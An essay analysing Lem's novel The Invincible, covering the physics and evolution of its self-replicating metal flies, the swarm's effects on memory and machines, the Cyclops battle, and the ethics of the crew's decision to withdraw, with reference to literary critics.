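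Heat escapes through the surface, so heat loss per kilogram also grows as 1/L. For a machine that has to stay warmer than the air, this loss about cancels the advantage of being small. The machine could avoid it by shutting down, going cold, and restarting in the morning. There is no obvious reason why a machine could not do this every night, although a mammal cannot.

Wind is harder to avoid. With air and gravity like the Earth's, a wind of 10 metres per second pushes on the one-metre cube with about a thousandth of the cube's weight. On the one-millimetre cube, the push is slightly greater than the weight. A machine that small must cling to something, shelter, or be carried along.

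Flying also takes a lot of power. A honeybee in flight uses several hundred watts per kilogram, more than the 200 watts per kilogram that the smallest cube collects in full sun. A sun-powered fly of that size could make short flights but would probably spend most of the day sitting still and charging.

Finally, some equipment can shrink only so far. A fly needs sensors, a controller and a means of movement, and if it builds copies, it also needs tools and a description of itself. Below a certain size these no longer fit, and extra power per kilogram is useless. Selection would favour the smallest machine that still holds everything it needs, or perhaps several machines that share the equipment. The lower limit depends on how the parts work, which Lem left open.

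### When thinking does not pay

In Lauda's passage about the losers, the clever machines fail because they are large and need a lot of energy, not because intelligence is itself a defect. It was natural to associate cleverness with bulk in the early 1960s, when, as Kukulak mentions, transistors had only just begun to shrink gigantic computers. If a clever controller can be as small as a stupid one, the argument about sunlight and size no longer counts against it, though the clever machine still has to build the controller and supply it with power.

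Using even a modest share of energy for thinking can leave a machine's descendants far outnumbered. Suppose a simple machine needs 100 days to collect the energy for a copy of itself. A clever rival collects the same amount of sunlight but uses a fifth of it for thinking, so it needs 125 days. If each line starts with one machine, loses none and has unlimited room, the simple line doubles about 36 times in ten years and the clever line about 29 times, leaving roughly 160 simple machines for every clever one. To keep up, the clever machine would have to use its intelligence to collect 25 per cent more energy, or save an equivalent amount in some other way.

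How much intelligence helps in gathering energy depends on the source. An animal has to find food that hides or runs away, and a better plan may well bring in a quarter more of it. Sunlight falls on the whole plain, so a machine that simply unfolds in the morning may collect nearly as much as one that can predict the sun's movements.

Hayles similarly notes that human intelligence requires a long childhood, many resources for each individual and a great deal of social support. This strategy has succeeded on Earth, but she sees no reason why it must succeed everywhere. Flies can do without this support because they are nearly identical and easy to replace. If a fly weighed as much as the smallest cube, the swarm would lose five milligrams of metal when that fly was destroyed.

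This does not prove that the clever machines had to lose. While there were still animals to fight and rival robots to outwit, the benefits of intelligence may have far outweighed its drawbacks, and clever machines could have flourished for a very long time. They might also have noticed that the light was failing and built up reserves, or destroyed the small machines while there were still few of them. Lauda must assume that they did neither, or that it did not help enough. This is the least secure part of his explanation, because there is no physical evidence that the clever machines existed.

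Lem went further in *Golem XIV*, a later book in which a supercomputer lectures humans. According to Jarzębski, one of the book's claims is that evolution does not always lead from worse technical solutions to better ones. Kukulak adds that Golem ranks the single cell above the many-celled body and regards the brain as a necessary evil. He reads the necrosphere as an early illustration of this thesis, in which simple units can combine into complicated structures.

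Lauda's hypothesis supports a weaker claim than Golem's. Simple forms do not always drive out complicated ones, since selection on Earth has preserved bacteria for billions of years and has also produced whales and human beings. If Lauda is right, simple machines prevailed on Regis III because energy was scarce for large machines and clever ones gained little by thinking.

### The missing account of inheritance

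Lauda's hypothesis assumes that the machines reproduce, a requirement that Hayles says Lem only "minimally fulfills". This is a large gap in the hypothesis, and it consists of several separate problems.

One question is how the flies inherit their design. A fly could carry a description of the kind von Neumann proposed in some form of memory. Alternatively, the builder could measure the parts of an existing fly and copy them, including any damage. A bent wing could then be passed on to later flies, and the design might soon decay.

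Another question is where new variants come from. Hayles writes of modifications "dictated by evolutionary processes", but this doesn't explain how they arose, because selection only multiplies variants that already exist. If the first robots were intelligent, they could have deliberately redesigned their offspring, as the machines do in Campbell's and Dick's stories. That would explain rapid early progress but not changes after the designers had died out, which would have had to come from accidents, such as errors in copying the description.

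Lauda's hypothesis requires copying errors to be rare, but not too rare. Suppose a robot's description consists of a million binary digits. If the copier gets one digit in a million wrong, about 37 per cent of the copies are perfect, and the rest supply variants for selection to work on. At ten errors per million, only about one copy in 22,000 is perfect, and if most errors do harm, the design deteriorates within a few generations. Good engineers would make the robots check every copy until errors practically never happened, but such robots could fill a planet without evolving. The Lyrans had no reason to build robots that copied less reliably. Perhaps the checking equipment broke down in some of the robots after the accident, but neither Lauda's suppositions nor Hayles's summary of them includes such a failure.

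The hardest problem is how such a small machine could build another. It has to obtain metal, shape it, and assemble parts much smaller than itself. Bacteria show that this is possible in principle, because they are about a thousandth of a millimetre long and contain both the instructions for building themselves and the means to carry them out. A one-millimetre cube has a billion times the volume of a cube a thousandth of a millimetre across, so there should be enough room. But a bacterium builds itself from molecules that enter through its wall and largely fit together by their own chemistry. A metal fly would have to start from rust and sand, and extracting iron takes high temperatures or strong electric currents, which are hard to manage in a body that loses heat so fast.

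The flies may not do this work alone. Kukulak calls the rooted machines symbionts, or partners that live together. The bushes, which stay in one place and can hold more equipment, might extract metal or even build flies. The flies would then reproduce with help, as Butler's machines do in *Erewhon*. This goes beyond anything Lauda proposes, but it would remove much of the difficulty. If the bushes held the descriptions and built the flies, selection would act on whole partnerships, and a fly would resemble a worker ant more than an independent animal.

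The general argument holds despite the gap. As long as the machines inherit small differences, selection works the same way whether the description is stored in a magnetic memory or a molecule. Chemists have watched populations of self-copying molecules grow shorter under similar pressure.

The hypothesis is less secure as a history of Regis III. It accounts for the empty land and the buried metal better than the meteorite does, and it explains the ruins without requiring any inhabitants. But it assumes that the machines could replicate themselves, which would be the hardest ability to engineer, and the expedition never has to show that a fly can build another fly. Lauda's argument gives the crew good reason to believe the swarm could have arisen without a designer, but much weaker reason to believe it arose as he describes.

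## How the cloud works and why the ship's weapons fail

Lauda's hypothesis explains why Regis III has flies, but not how Horpach can fight them. The crew have seen clouds at close range, and their scientists have a handful of captured flies to test in the laboratory. They learn a good deal about single flies from the tests but much less about clouds, because a handful is far too few to form one.

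### A single fly

A fly is a black metallic crystal with three identical arms joined at a thicker middle, like the letter Y. The arms store and convert the energy that the fly gets from sunlight. Depending on how the crystals in an arm compress, they produce an electric field, a magnetic field, or an alternating field that heats the middle of the fly. Hot air then streams out on one side and gives the fly a weak push the other way.

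This is an inefficient way to fly. Suppose a fly weighs five milligrams, like the one-millimetre cube in the earlier calculation, and its jet is one millimetre square. To hover, it has to push out about eight milligrams of air every second. Heating that air by 100 °C would take about 0.8 watts, some 800 times the power that the cube collects in full sun, so the fly would have to charge for 13 minutes to hover for one second. Lem's flies must be lighter or more efficient than this, but he plausibly makes a single fly a weak flier. It mostly flutters, and in the laboratory it cannot steer precisely.

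A single fly can rise, hover, drop, and move towards or away from a stimulus. The scientists try to destroy individual flies with heat, chemicals, radiation and force fields, and the flies do nothing to defend themselves. Killing one is about as hard as killing a beetle, though the fly's shell is harder to crush.

A few flies joined together behave differently from a single fly. When the scientists apply a magnetic field, the group produces an opposite field that cancels it. When they heat the group, it gives off infrared radiation to shed the heat. Both responses are negative feedback, like a thermostat's. They also suggest how an "attack" could happen without hostility. A much larger group would respond to a much larger disturbance in the same way, and the response might destroy the source of the disturbance.

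Each fly contains two sets of circuits. One controls its movements. The other seems to be a fragment of something bigger and would work only when a great many flies join together.

### From flies to a cloud

The flies assemble when something threatens them, such as gunfire or a strong field. Human brains apparently contribute too, since Rohan later walks among the flies unharmed using a device that hides his brain activity.

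A brain is hard to detect because its magnetic field is so weak. Just outside the skull, a working human brain produces a field of at most about a trillionth of a tesla, some fifty million times weaker than the Earth's. Hospitals usually measure it in shielded rooms, with sensors a few centimetres from the head. A million flies could detect it from farther away by pooling their readings, because random errors partly cancel, and the average of a million readings is about a thousand times more precise than one. But the field falls off roughly with the cube of the distance, so a thousandfold gain in precision extends the range only tenfold, and the flies would still have to come within a metre or so.

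Lem leaves open how the alarm spreads from one fly to the next. A simple model shows how a small disturbance could die out while a slightly larger one raised a cloud. Suppose that a hundred flies are alarmed, and that each alarmed fly alarms R others, and so on. If R is 0.9, each round is smaller than the last, and the alarm dies out after reaching about a thousand flies in all. If R is 1.1, the hundredth round alone adds more than a million. Anything that makes the flies a little more excitable, such as an antimatter explosion, could push R past 1.

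When flies gather, they link up by the tips of their arms. One fly can hold three neighbours this way, and it can also attach an arm to the middle of another fly, so the structure can grow in layers. The tips do not have to touch, because the magnetic fields between them keep the flies in place. A cloud can therefore stretch, fold and let things pass through it without breaking up.

The flies fly better in larger numbers, which the novel attributes to the shape of the linked mass. Warm air would also help, because a black cloud in sunlight heats the air inside it and the rising air carries the flies upwards, whereas a lone fly loses its heat to the wind. Large clouds travel fast and can climb to the top of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. On Earth, the top of this layer is ten kilometres up or more.

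The second set of circuits also starts to work, and the cloud begins to act as one body, changing its shape and direction in response to whatever irritates it. Hayles compares this with a school of fish, in which each fish follows the four or five nearest to it, and the one closest to a predator in effect turns the whole school. The comparison fits the cloud's movements better than its circuits, because the fragments inside the flies appear to connect to each other, which the brains of schooling fish do not.

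One of the expedition's scientists supposes that more flies join the cloud when the problem is harder, so that it forms as large a brain as it needs. None of the experts on board knows of any machine built like this. But the swarm may not need to measure difficulty. Harder problems for the flies are usually more violent, and a more violent disturbance alarms more of them, so the crew would see larger clouds facing larger threats either way.

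The crew do not find out how much a cloud remembers. A cloud must lose whatever it stores in the links between flies when those links break. Each fly would keep what it stores in its own body, but that would be only a small part of what the cloud held, and the next cloud might form from different flies. The most secure "memory" in the swarm is the inherited design, which fixes how flies respond to heat, fields and attack, so a cloud could fight well even if it remembered no earlier starship.

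When the irritation stops, the magnetic fields between the flies reverse, so their arms repel instead of attract, and the cloud breaks up into harmless individuals. This may also be why the clouds leave people alive. If an active human mind helps keep the alarm going, a man whose mind has gone blank no longer does so.

### Can a magnetic field erase a memory?

The cloud's field cripples both electronic brains and human memory. The effect on people is the least believable thing about the cloud, but not because the field is too weak.

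A steady magnetic field would not erase a person's memory. Patients in hospital scanners lie in fields of 1.5 or 3 teslas, tens of thousands of times as strong as the Earth's, and keep their memories. A changing field, however, drives electric currents through anything that conducts, including brain tissue. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, doctors hold a coil against the scalp and produce a field that rises to about 1.5 to 2 teslas in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. The electric field in the brain beneath reaches about 100 volts per metre, which makes nerve cells fire and, if the coil is over the right spot, makes the patient's thumb twitch.

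Flies packed around a head could manage with a weaker field than the coil's, because theirs would change through the whole head at once. If a magnetic field B changes evenly throughout the head, the electric field E at a distance r from the middle is

E = (r / 2) × (change in B per second)

At the surface of the brain, r is about 7 centimetres, so 100 volts per metre requires the magnetic field to change by about 2,900 teslas per second. A rise to 0.3 teslas in a ten-thousandth of a second is enough. Filling a sphere 40 centimetres across with such a field takes about 1,200 joules. A million one-millimetre flies, weighing five kilograms in total, would collect that much energy in little more than a second of full sun, but they would have to release it about ten thousand times faster.

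The weapon would be impractical at a distance, because filling a cubic kilometre with the same field would take the energy of 8,500 tonnes of TNT for every pulse. The flies would therefore have to swarm around each victim's head.

The formula also gives a weak electric field near the middle of the head, where r is small. The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, lies well below the surface and would get a weaker field than the outer layers.

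But making nerve cells fire is different from erasing what they have learned. Patients with depression receive thousands of pulses a day from such coils for weeks without losing their memories. A rapid, powerful series of pulses can set off an epileptic seizure, and psychiatrists have induced seizures this way as a possible gentler substitute for electroconvulsive therapy.

Electroconvulsive therapy is the better guide to what a shock can do to memory. A doctor passes a current of a little under one ampere through the head of an anaesthetised patient for a few seconds, which causes a seizure. A normal course has six to twelve sessions, and patients are confused for a while after each one. Many lose memories from the weeks and months before treatment, some from years before, and part of the loss can be permanent. Patients can still speak, walk, recognise their families and use a spoon.

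The closest real parallel to the novel is an abuse of this treatment, though it did less damage over weeks than Lem's cloud does in a single attack. In Montreal in the 1950s and early 1960s, the psychiatrist Ewen Cameron tried to break down his patients' habits of mind, which he called "depatterning", by keeping them in drugged sleep for weeks and giving them far more shocks than usual. Some patients became incontinent, could not feed themselves, and did not know where they were. In a follow-up study that two of his successors at the hospital published in 1967, most of those who answered still had memory gaps of six months to ten years. The infantile state generally passed, and patients regained speech and everyday skills, but they might not recover years of memories.

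A brain resists this kind of erasure because long-term memory depends on the connections between nerve cells, which are physical structures and remain when electrical activity stops. A magnetic tape is easier to erase because it stores information as a pattern of magnetisation, which a strong field destroys. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient to below 20 °C and halt the circulation, until the brain shows no electrical activity. Patients normally wake with their old memories.

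A real cloud of this kind might cause seizures in everyone it surrounded. That would be enough to defeat a landing party, and it could easily kill people in dangerous terrain. But most survivors would regain consciousness within hours and would still know how to feed themselves. The deaths on the Condor require a much deeper and more lasting loss of mental function, which medicine does not support. Hayles instead suggests that the infantile crewmen may be a metaphor for humanity, which turns out to be at kindergarten level compared with what it meets in the universe.

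The cloud's effect on machines is much easier to believe. Computers of the early 1960s stored data in tiny magnetic rings, and switching one took a field of less than a thousandth of a tesla. A field of 0.3 teslas would have scrambled the data. Modern memory chips store data as electric charge and can tolerate a steady magnetic field, but a fast-changing one may still induce damaging currents in their wiring.

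A field that changes as fast as the medical coil's loses nearly two thirds of its strength in every millimetre and a half of aluminium, so a hull would stop it and a closed metal helmet would help a good deal. The flies could therefore have hurt the crew of the Condor only through an open hatch or outside the ship. A slowly changing field passes easily through aluminium. It would induce too little current to harm a person, but it could still ruin a magnetic memory behind the plating. The flies can produce both kinds of field if the laboratory is right about their arms.

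### The battle of the Cyclops

Lem once said that readers who took *The Invincible* for a tale of space adventure, full of mysterious dangers and shooting, would be partly right. The remark appears in an article by the Russian critic Konstantin Pozdnyakov, *Особенности фантастического в романе С. Лема «Непобедимый»*. The Cyclops, the most powerful machine that the Invincible can send out over land, does most of the shooting.

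The uncrewed Cyclops has an electronic brain, a force shield and a gun that fires antimatter. Antimatter turns into energy on contact with an equal mass of ordinary matter, and one gram of it releases as much energy as 43,000 tonnes of TNT, or nearly three Hiroshima bombs.

The clouds have already struck down men on the ground, so Horpach sends the Cyclops alone into the ravines where the flies gather, while the officers watch on the ship's screens. A cloud forms and comes down on the machine. The shield keeps the flies off while the Cyclops fires, and the explosions tear enormous holes in the cloud and melt the rock. More flies arrive and fill the holes. For some time the Cyclops seems to withstand the attack.

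Then the Cyclops begins to act strangely and stops obeying the ship, because the cloud has damaged its brain. Either a magnetic field can pass through the Cyclops's shield, as light and gases do, or the shield failed somewhere for a moment. The cloud soon breaks off the fight.

The engines and the gun still work, however. The Cyclops wanders away, then returns towards the Invincible during the night and attacks its own side. The crew have to destroy it with the ship's weapons. The cloud therefore endangers the Invincible most through a human gun, hours after the cloud itself has gone. Nothing suggests that the flies steered the Cyclops or planned its return.

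The same kind of damage that leaves a man helpless makes the Cyclops dangerous. A soldier has to learn to load and aim a weapon, so he loses that skill along with everything else he has learned. Engineers built the ability to fight into the Cyclops, and it evidently lost the ability to identify its enemies. Lem.pl describes mechanical devices, including those made by humans, as programmed to fight by reflex until they destroy themselves. This fits the Cyclops even better than the flies, which disperse when the disturbance is over.

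### Why more firepower does not help

The antimatter gun does kill flies. Their small size helps them live on sunlight, but it also makes them heat up quickly in the flash of an explosion. An exposed one-millimetre metal fly would melt about four kilometres from a one-megaton blast, where the flash would only scorch the surface of a large machine. Flies deep inside a cloud would last longer because the outer ones would shade them.

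The planet's size makes the swarm difficult to destroy. Even on the generous assumption that a one-megaton explosion destroys every fly within five kilometres, each explosion would clear only about 80 square kilometres. If half the surface of Regis III is land, clearing that half would take about 900,000 explosions and more than twenty tonnes of antimatter. The crew would have to finish before the wind and the flies' own movements refilled the cleared areas, and they could not do it without wrecking the planet.

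Even heavy losses would set the swarm back only temporarily. If the ship destroyed 99 of every 100 flies, the survivors would need fewer than seven doublings to make up the loss. At the simple machine's rate of one copy every 100 days, that would take less than two years. The Invincible cannot replace a Cyclops or a crewman on Regis III.

Horpach's weapons also suit enemies that have something vital to hit. A cloud has no headquarters, because the circuits that govern it are spread over all its flies. If each shot destroys a random tenth of what is left of its target, then after ten shots a cloud almost certainly still has about 35 per cent of its flies, which can link up again. A machine with a single brain in one place has lost as much on average, but there is about a 65 per cent chance that its brain has been destroyed, which would finish it.

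Heavy fire might break up a cloud if it left too few flies for the larger circuit to work. A great many separate flies would still remain, harmless and hard to find, and they could assemble again the next time something disturbs them. From the ship, this would be difficult to distinguish from a cloud dispersing after it has won a fight.

The Invincible would have to win entirely by destroying the swarm, which takes more resources than any other way of winning. The machines feel no fear, and the swarm has no commander who could order a retreat or surrender. Human armies, by contrast, usually give up long before the last soldier is dead. Soldiers run away, officers lose touch with their units, and governments ask for terms, so a terrifying weapon can win a war by killing only a small part of the enemy.

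Heavier fire may even make matters worse. In the model of the spreading alarm, each explosion kills the flies nearest to it and excites those farther away. When R is above 1, the gun can attract more flies than it destroys.

All of the ship's defences depend on men or computers to find the target, tell friend from enemy, and decide when to fire, and the cloud can disable both. The more powerful a weapon is, the more dangerous it becomes when the mind controlling it fails. A Cyclops that has lost its memory, for example, is a danger to a starship.

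The crew could get around this by dropping bombs with simple mechanical fuses, which have nothing for a magnetic field to erase. They could also stay in orbit, far above the highest point a cloud can reach, and be safe from the flies. But from there they could only bomb the planet, which would be unlikely to destroy enough of the flies, and they could not look for the four missing men.

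## The decision to stop fighting and leave

After the battle, Horpach knows that his weapons cannot rid Regis III of the flies, and the ship stays only because four men are still missing. Any who survived the cloud probably have the minds of infants.

### What the crew could do

In a passage Kukulak cites, the crew considers trying to destroy the necrosphere across the whole planet. Success would make Regis III safe for later ships. By the earlier estimate, it would take about 900,000 explosions of one megaton each, more than forty times the explosive power of the whole American nuclear arsenal at its peak in 1960. Any missing man still alive would die, and so might the sea animals, the last native life on the planet. The plan would work only if no pocket of flies survived to multiply again. Kukulak compares this destruction to three earlier disasters on Regis III: the supernova, the arrival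 of the Lyran robots, and a cooling of the climate. The humans would be ruining the planet deliberately, whereas the Lyrans did so by accident.

Horpach could instead keep fighting around the ravines where the flies gather, to clear the ground long enough to search it. The ship can move, and Oramus notes that it changes its landing place twice in the novel, although he thinks an 18,000-tonne tower balancing on its exhaust would have fallen over. But each attempt would expose more men or machines to the cloud, and the explosions might attract more flies than they destroyed. The gunners would also be firing antimatter into ravines where the missing men may be lying. A local battle would make sense if the swarm gave up ground when its losses mounted, but it has shown no sign of doing so.

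If the ship leaves at once, nobody else has to die. The flies cannot follow, because they need air to fly. But Horpach would be abandoning four men, one of whom might still be alive, and the rest of the crew would know that he might do the same to them.

He could also send one man on foot, and leave once the man has returned or is clearly lost. The searcher could find out whether the missing men are alive, and perhaps bring back a survivor, at the risk of one more life. Only this plan relies on what the laboratory learned about the flies. If they react to disturbances and not to trespassers, a man who causes very little disturbance may be able to walk among them.

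### Horpach's conversation with Rohan

As Hayles describes the scene, Horpach leaves Rohan to decide whether to put another crew member in grave danger to search for four men who are almost certainly dead. Both officers expect the search to fail but think somebody has to make it, and Rohan goes himself.

Rohan has less freedom here than he seems to. Refusing would mean abandoning the four, and picking another man would mean sending him on a journey that Rohan considers hopeless. He can hardly stay behind without feeling ashamed, and an experienced commander would know that. Still, an order would have given him no choice, and a man who may die for no military purpose has a good claim to decide for himself.

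Hayles finds three assumptions behind the search: human life is precious, crew members' solidarity depends on believing that their shipmates will do everything possible to save them, and every person is unique. An example with invented figures shows why these assumptions matter. If the searcher has a 1 per cent chance of bringing back one living man and a 30 per cent chance of dying, the search saves 0.01 lives on average and loses 0.3, so Horpach would take off if he counted only the lives directly at stake.

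Solidarity could make up for the loss of 0.29 lives, which is less than 0.4 of a percentage point for each member of a crew of about eighty. If men who trust their shipmates to come for them panic less, and are even that much likelier to survive later voyages as a result, the search loses no lives on balance, in expectation. But if trust were all that mattered, it would be enough for Rohan to hide behind a rock until evening and then report that he had found nobody. Most people would find that contemptible, so they must think the ship owes something to the four men themselves.

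Armed forces sometimes accept worse odds than these. In April 1972, the North Vietnamese shot down Iceal Hambleton, an American airman, and eleven men died in American attempts to reach him by air. Thomas Norris, a US Navy SEAL, and Nguyen Van Kiet, a South Vietnamese commando, then disguised themselves as fishermen and brought him out in a small boat. Hambleton had a radio, so his rescuers knew he was alive. Horpach has heard nothing from his four men, and he limits further losses by risking only one more man.

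### Rohan's walk

Rohan carries a device that hides the activity of his brain. Masking the brain's magnetic field with a false one would be easier than blocking it, because the field changes slowly and would pass through a thin metal cap. A loop of wire twenty centimetres across needs about two millionths of an ampere to produce a field ten times as strong as the brain's, and a watch battery could supply that current for years. If the false field copied the slow rhythms of a deeply unconscious brain, the flies might not react to the real field.

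Rohan walks through canyons covered with bushes and flies. Oramus complains that he behaves as if he were on a picnic. Rohan chews cubes of food concentrate, washes them down with water from a stream, and throws away his breathing set when the oxygen runs out. Oramus calls drinking the water a mad risk and wonders why the crew ever bothered with masks. He also suggests that Rohan behaves this way because he has more or less stopped caring whether he lives.

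If the pressure on Regis III is like the Earth's, air with 16 per cent oxygen is about as breathable as the air in Mexico City, so the missing men would not necessarily have suffocated when their oxygen supply ran out. There was also water in the area, but a man with the mind of an infant would have had to find the stream by chance to drink from it, and people rarely live more than a few days without water.

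Rohan finds some of the missing men dead and none alive. He collects what evidence he can and walks back to the ship unharmed, thanks partly to the device and partly to his calm, unthreatening behaviour.

Rohan's return is the expedition's best evidence that people can go among the flies without fighting them. Bałdyga writes that every encounter with the machines is bound to end in fighting, but Rohan's does not. The crew cannot tell whether the device or his calm protected him, because he relied on both. They also learn little about the odds from a single walk, since he could have come back even if half of all such searchers died.

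The machines fascinate Rohan, and he plans to ask his superiors to leave the planet as it is. He concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us". Hayles takes this as Lem's own challenge to the human-centred ethics with which people exploit the Earth.

### Reasons for leaving the machines alone

Nobody can negotiate with the swarm, so, as Bałdyga observes, the ethical question is only about what the humans do. They have several independent reasons for restraint. To separate them, suppose the ship's engineers found a radio signal that would switch off every fly for good, with no risk or loss to the crew.

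One argument for leaving is that Horpach cannot beat the swarm with the weapons he has without unacceptable losses. This argument involves no regard for the flies, and would apply equally to fighting the weather. It would no longer hold if he had the signal, because he could then win with tolerable losses.

The argument against revenge would still hold, because revenge makes sense only against someone who has done wrong. In Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick* (1851), the mate Starbuck objects to Captain Ahab's hunt for the whale that took Ahab's leg, calling it "Vengeance on a dumb brute!" The objection applies even more strongly to the flies, since a whale can feel the harpoon but the flies, as far as the expedition can tell, feel nothing.

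Retaliation can also be meant to deter the next attack. According to Bałdyga, Jarzębski compares space in the novel to Polynesia under the patrol of European warships. In 1865 one such ship, HMS *Curaçoa*, shelled villages on the Pacific island of Tanna as punishment after missionaries and traders complained. The shelling was brutal, but the islanders could understand a threat. The swarm cannot, so punishing it would not deter further attacks.

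The swarm's lack of intentions removes one motive for destroying it, but Horpach could still send the signal for another reason. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and health workers had eradicated it by 1980 without supposing that the virus meant any harm.

The only argument against the signal itself, and the hardest to support, is that people ought to leave the necrosphere as it is. If the flies feel nothing, switching them off does not hurt them. Their value would have to come from being the product of millions of years of an evolution unlike any that people have seen elsewhere. That is at least a good reason to keep some of them for study. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still keep the smallpox virus, chiefly for research. A jar of flies would preserve much less, because a jar holds too few to form a cloud, and anyone who wanted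 to study clouds would need the planet.

Rohan seems to want more than a research reserve. Hayles thinks his view deserves respect because he has crossed the planet on foot and breathed its air. He learned on the walk how the flies behave around a quiet man, but not whether they have a right to the land. A defender of the sea animals could agree with Rohan that not everything is for humans, and reply that perhaps the land of Regis III is for the descendants of its fish, which cannot settle it while the flies are there. Rohan would then have to explain why the machines, which came later, have the better claim.

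The duty to search for the missing men is a different kind of reason for restraint. It rules out leaving at once, as well as a bombardment while a man may be alive in the ravines. The search sets the crew apart from the swarm more sharply than anything else they do. A fly has no reason to go back for another fly, since any replacement is just as good. Jarzębski describes Lem's view of nature in similar terms, with individuals mattering only while they can pass on valuable genes. Four men with erased memories would be no use to the ship, yet the crew risk their navigator to look for them.

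### The "ability to stop"

Jarzębski counts *The Invincible* among Lem's novels with a definite conclusion, and thinks most of those conclusions are moral. In his view, morality is the truly human contribution to the history of the world, and softens the immoralism of the Darwinian model. In an afterword to the novel, he says the human advantage is an "ability to stop", to overcome the Darwinian instinct to fight for dominance, rather than the power to annihilate an enemy. Lem.pl similarly describes reasoning beings as the only ones able to free themselves from "the fatalism of destruction".

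In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction that shows why stopping can be difficult. The two highest bidders for a dollar both pay, but only the highest gets the dollar. A bidder who has offered 95 cents against a rival's dollar loses 95 cents if he stops. If he bids $1.05 and wins, he loses only five cents, so the bidding easily passes a dollar. Horpach is in a similar position, because each loss seems wasted unless the next attack succeeds. He is worse off than Shubik's bidder, though, because the swarm won't drop out as a rival bidder might.

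But stopping is not peculiar to human beings. Animals often break off fights, and selection can explain why. In a model that the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s, two animals compete for something worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers injuries that cost it C. If both always fight to the end, each wins half the time, so on average each gets

(V − C) / 2

With V = 2 and C = 10, the result is −4. An animal that runs away as soon as the other attacks gets 0, so in a population where all the others fight to the end, it leaves more offspring than they do. Selection favours at least some retreat wherever an injury reduces fitness more than the prize increases it, so Jarzębski is wrong to treat retreat as a victory over Darwinian instinct. A cloud also stops fighting, because it breaks up when the disturbance ends.

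Unlike the cloud, the crew can stop fighting while the provocation continues. The flies are still there, and the crew remember their dead. But a retreat that saves the ship serves the crew's own interests, and an animal such as a wolf might also retreat to save itself. Jarzębski's idea better fits the search and Rohan's wish to protect the planet, because the crew have little to gain from either.

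### The retreat in *Eden*

Horpach gives up only after his strongest machine has failed, so his retreat may be no more than prudence. Lem had already written about a more difficult retreat in *Eden*. The natives of that planet are killing mutants left by a failed project of genetic modification. The six visitors from Earth have an armoured vehicle, Defender, with an antiproton launcher. In a passage in Culture.pl's *Eden*, the crew's Doctor warns that another expedition to the city "will mean war", because the crew could get there only in Defender and would soon be shooting instead of gathering information.

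Critics disagree about the visitors' departure. Jarzębski sees it as an act of tolerance, but also a concession. Świerczek (2014), in *Problemy etyczne w literaturze fantastyczno-naukowej Stanisława Lema*, a thesis on ethics in Lem's science fiction, calls it a capitulation. She thinks it confirms that the visitors cannot see beyond human ideas, although she grants that they take away some information that may be true.

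In his essay "The Doctrine of Non-interference", Oramus dates Lem's full maturity as a writer from *Eden*. Under the principle in his title, visitors should not change how another world runs, even when they dislike what they see. This is harder to defend on Eden, where the visitors leave victims behind, than on Regis III, where the machines wiped out the land animals long ago. But the visitors to Eden are more clearly choosing to hold back, because they still have a weapon that works, while Horpach's crew could not have won anyway.

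Bałdyga also points out that, although *The Invincible* and *Eden* have nearly the same plot, Horpach's crew come to Regis III deliberately, on a rescue mission, while the visitors to Eden arrive by accident. Horpach therefore cannot simply apologise for trespassing and leave, because he has obligations to the men he brought.

Rohan's wish is a better test of virtue than the ship's departure, because the fleet could come back. According to figures Kukulak collected from the novel, the base is one parsec (a little over three light years) from Regis III, so a stronger force could arrive about seven years after the Invincible leaves. If the fleet had a weapon that worked and still left the planet alone, that would be restraint in the full sense. The story ends before anyone has to make that choice, and Oramus remarks that the later fate of the surviving crew is a mystery.

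### If the flies could reach Earth

The flies cannot leave Regis III by themselves, but the Invincible could carry them. The scientists have captured some, and others could be in the hull or the vehicles. Nobody knows whether a fly can build another fly. If each fly can make one copy every 100 days, a single fly could become about 70 billion in ten years. The crew should therefore destroy their specimens and clean the ship before they go. Even Rohan could bring a fly back in his clothes, so the search would be harder to justify if Earth were at risk.

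A real threat to Earth would justify much greater sacrifices, and people may defend themselves against something that has no intentions, as they did against smallpox. Few would protect the necrosphere at the risk of billions of lives. But the threat would not make Horpach's weapons more effective, and the swarm could soon replace even heavy losses. A ban on landings, enforced by ships in orbit, would protect Earth better and require far less sacrifice. The case for destroying the flies would be strong only if they could travel without human help and people had a weapon that could kill them all.

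Leaving is a good answer on Regis III because several things happen to be true there.

| Condition | On Regis III | If it did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| People can go where the machines cannot follow | Flies need air to fly | Leaving would only postpone the danger |
| The machines stop when people stop | A cloud breaks up when nothing disturbs it | A ceasefire would not protect anyone |
| People do not need what the machines control | The land is an empty desert | Restraint would go on costing people something |
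| Leaving abandons no victims | The land animals died out long ago | The crew would face the same choice as the visitors to Eden |
| Somebody else made the machines | The Lyrans did, if Lauda is right | The crew would be responsible for the harm |

Several of these conditions do not hold for the machines that people are still building. The builders live on the same planet as their machines, so they have nowhere to withdraw to. They usually want what a machine does for them, so they would lose something by giving it up. They are also responsible for the harm it causes, whereas Horpach is not responsible for the flies.

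The builders also have choices that Horpach never had. They can change a design, test it in a closed place, keep a way to switch the machines off, or decide not to build them. On Regis III, the Lyrans had those choices millions of years before the Invincible landed, and Lauda can only guess what went wrong on their ship.

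## How the novel has been read and reused since 1964

Until the 1980s, most critics treated *The Invincible* as a well-made adventure story with a moral at the end. In that decade Lem turned to the choices machine builders have, and wrote two works in which people deliberately set tiny weapons evolving.

### The first readers

Kukulak has traced how Polish critics read the book in its first two decades. They usually placed it in the middle of Lem's career, among his conventional science fiction, and Ryszard Handke, writing in 1969, saw its originality mainly in the details. Krywak argued in 1974 that the crew's excellent machines lead them only to escalate, while their humanity leads them to consider retreat. If that is the novel's point, the flies and the Cyclops serve mainly to make the story attractive, and how they work hardly matters.

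The American science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon reviewed the English translation in the November 1973 issue of *Galaxy*. He called the novel "SF in the grand tradition" and praised its hard science and vivid descriptions, much the same qualities that had led Polish critics to think it conventional. *Magazine Review* (2019), a blogger's account of that issue, lists four East European books and a new Robert Heinlein novel in Sturgeon's column.

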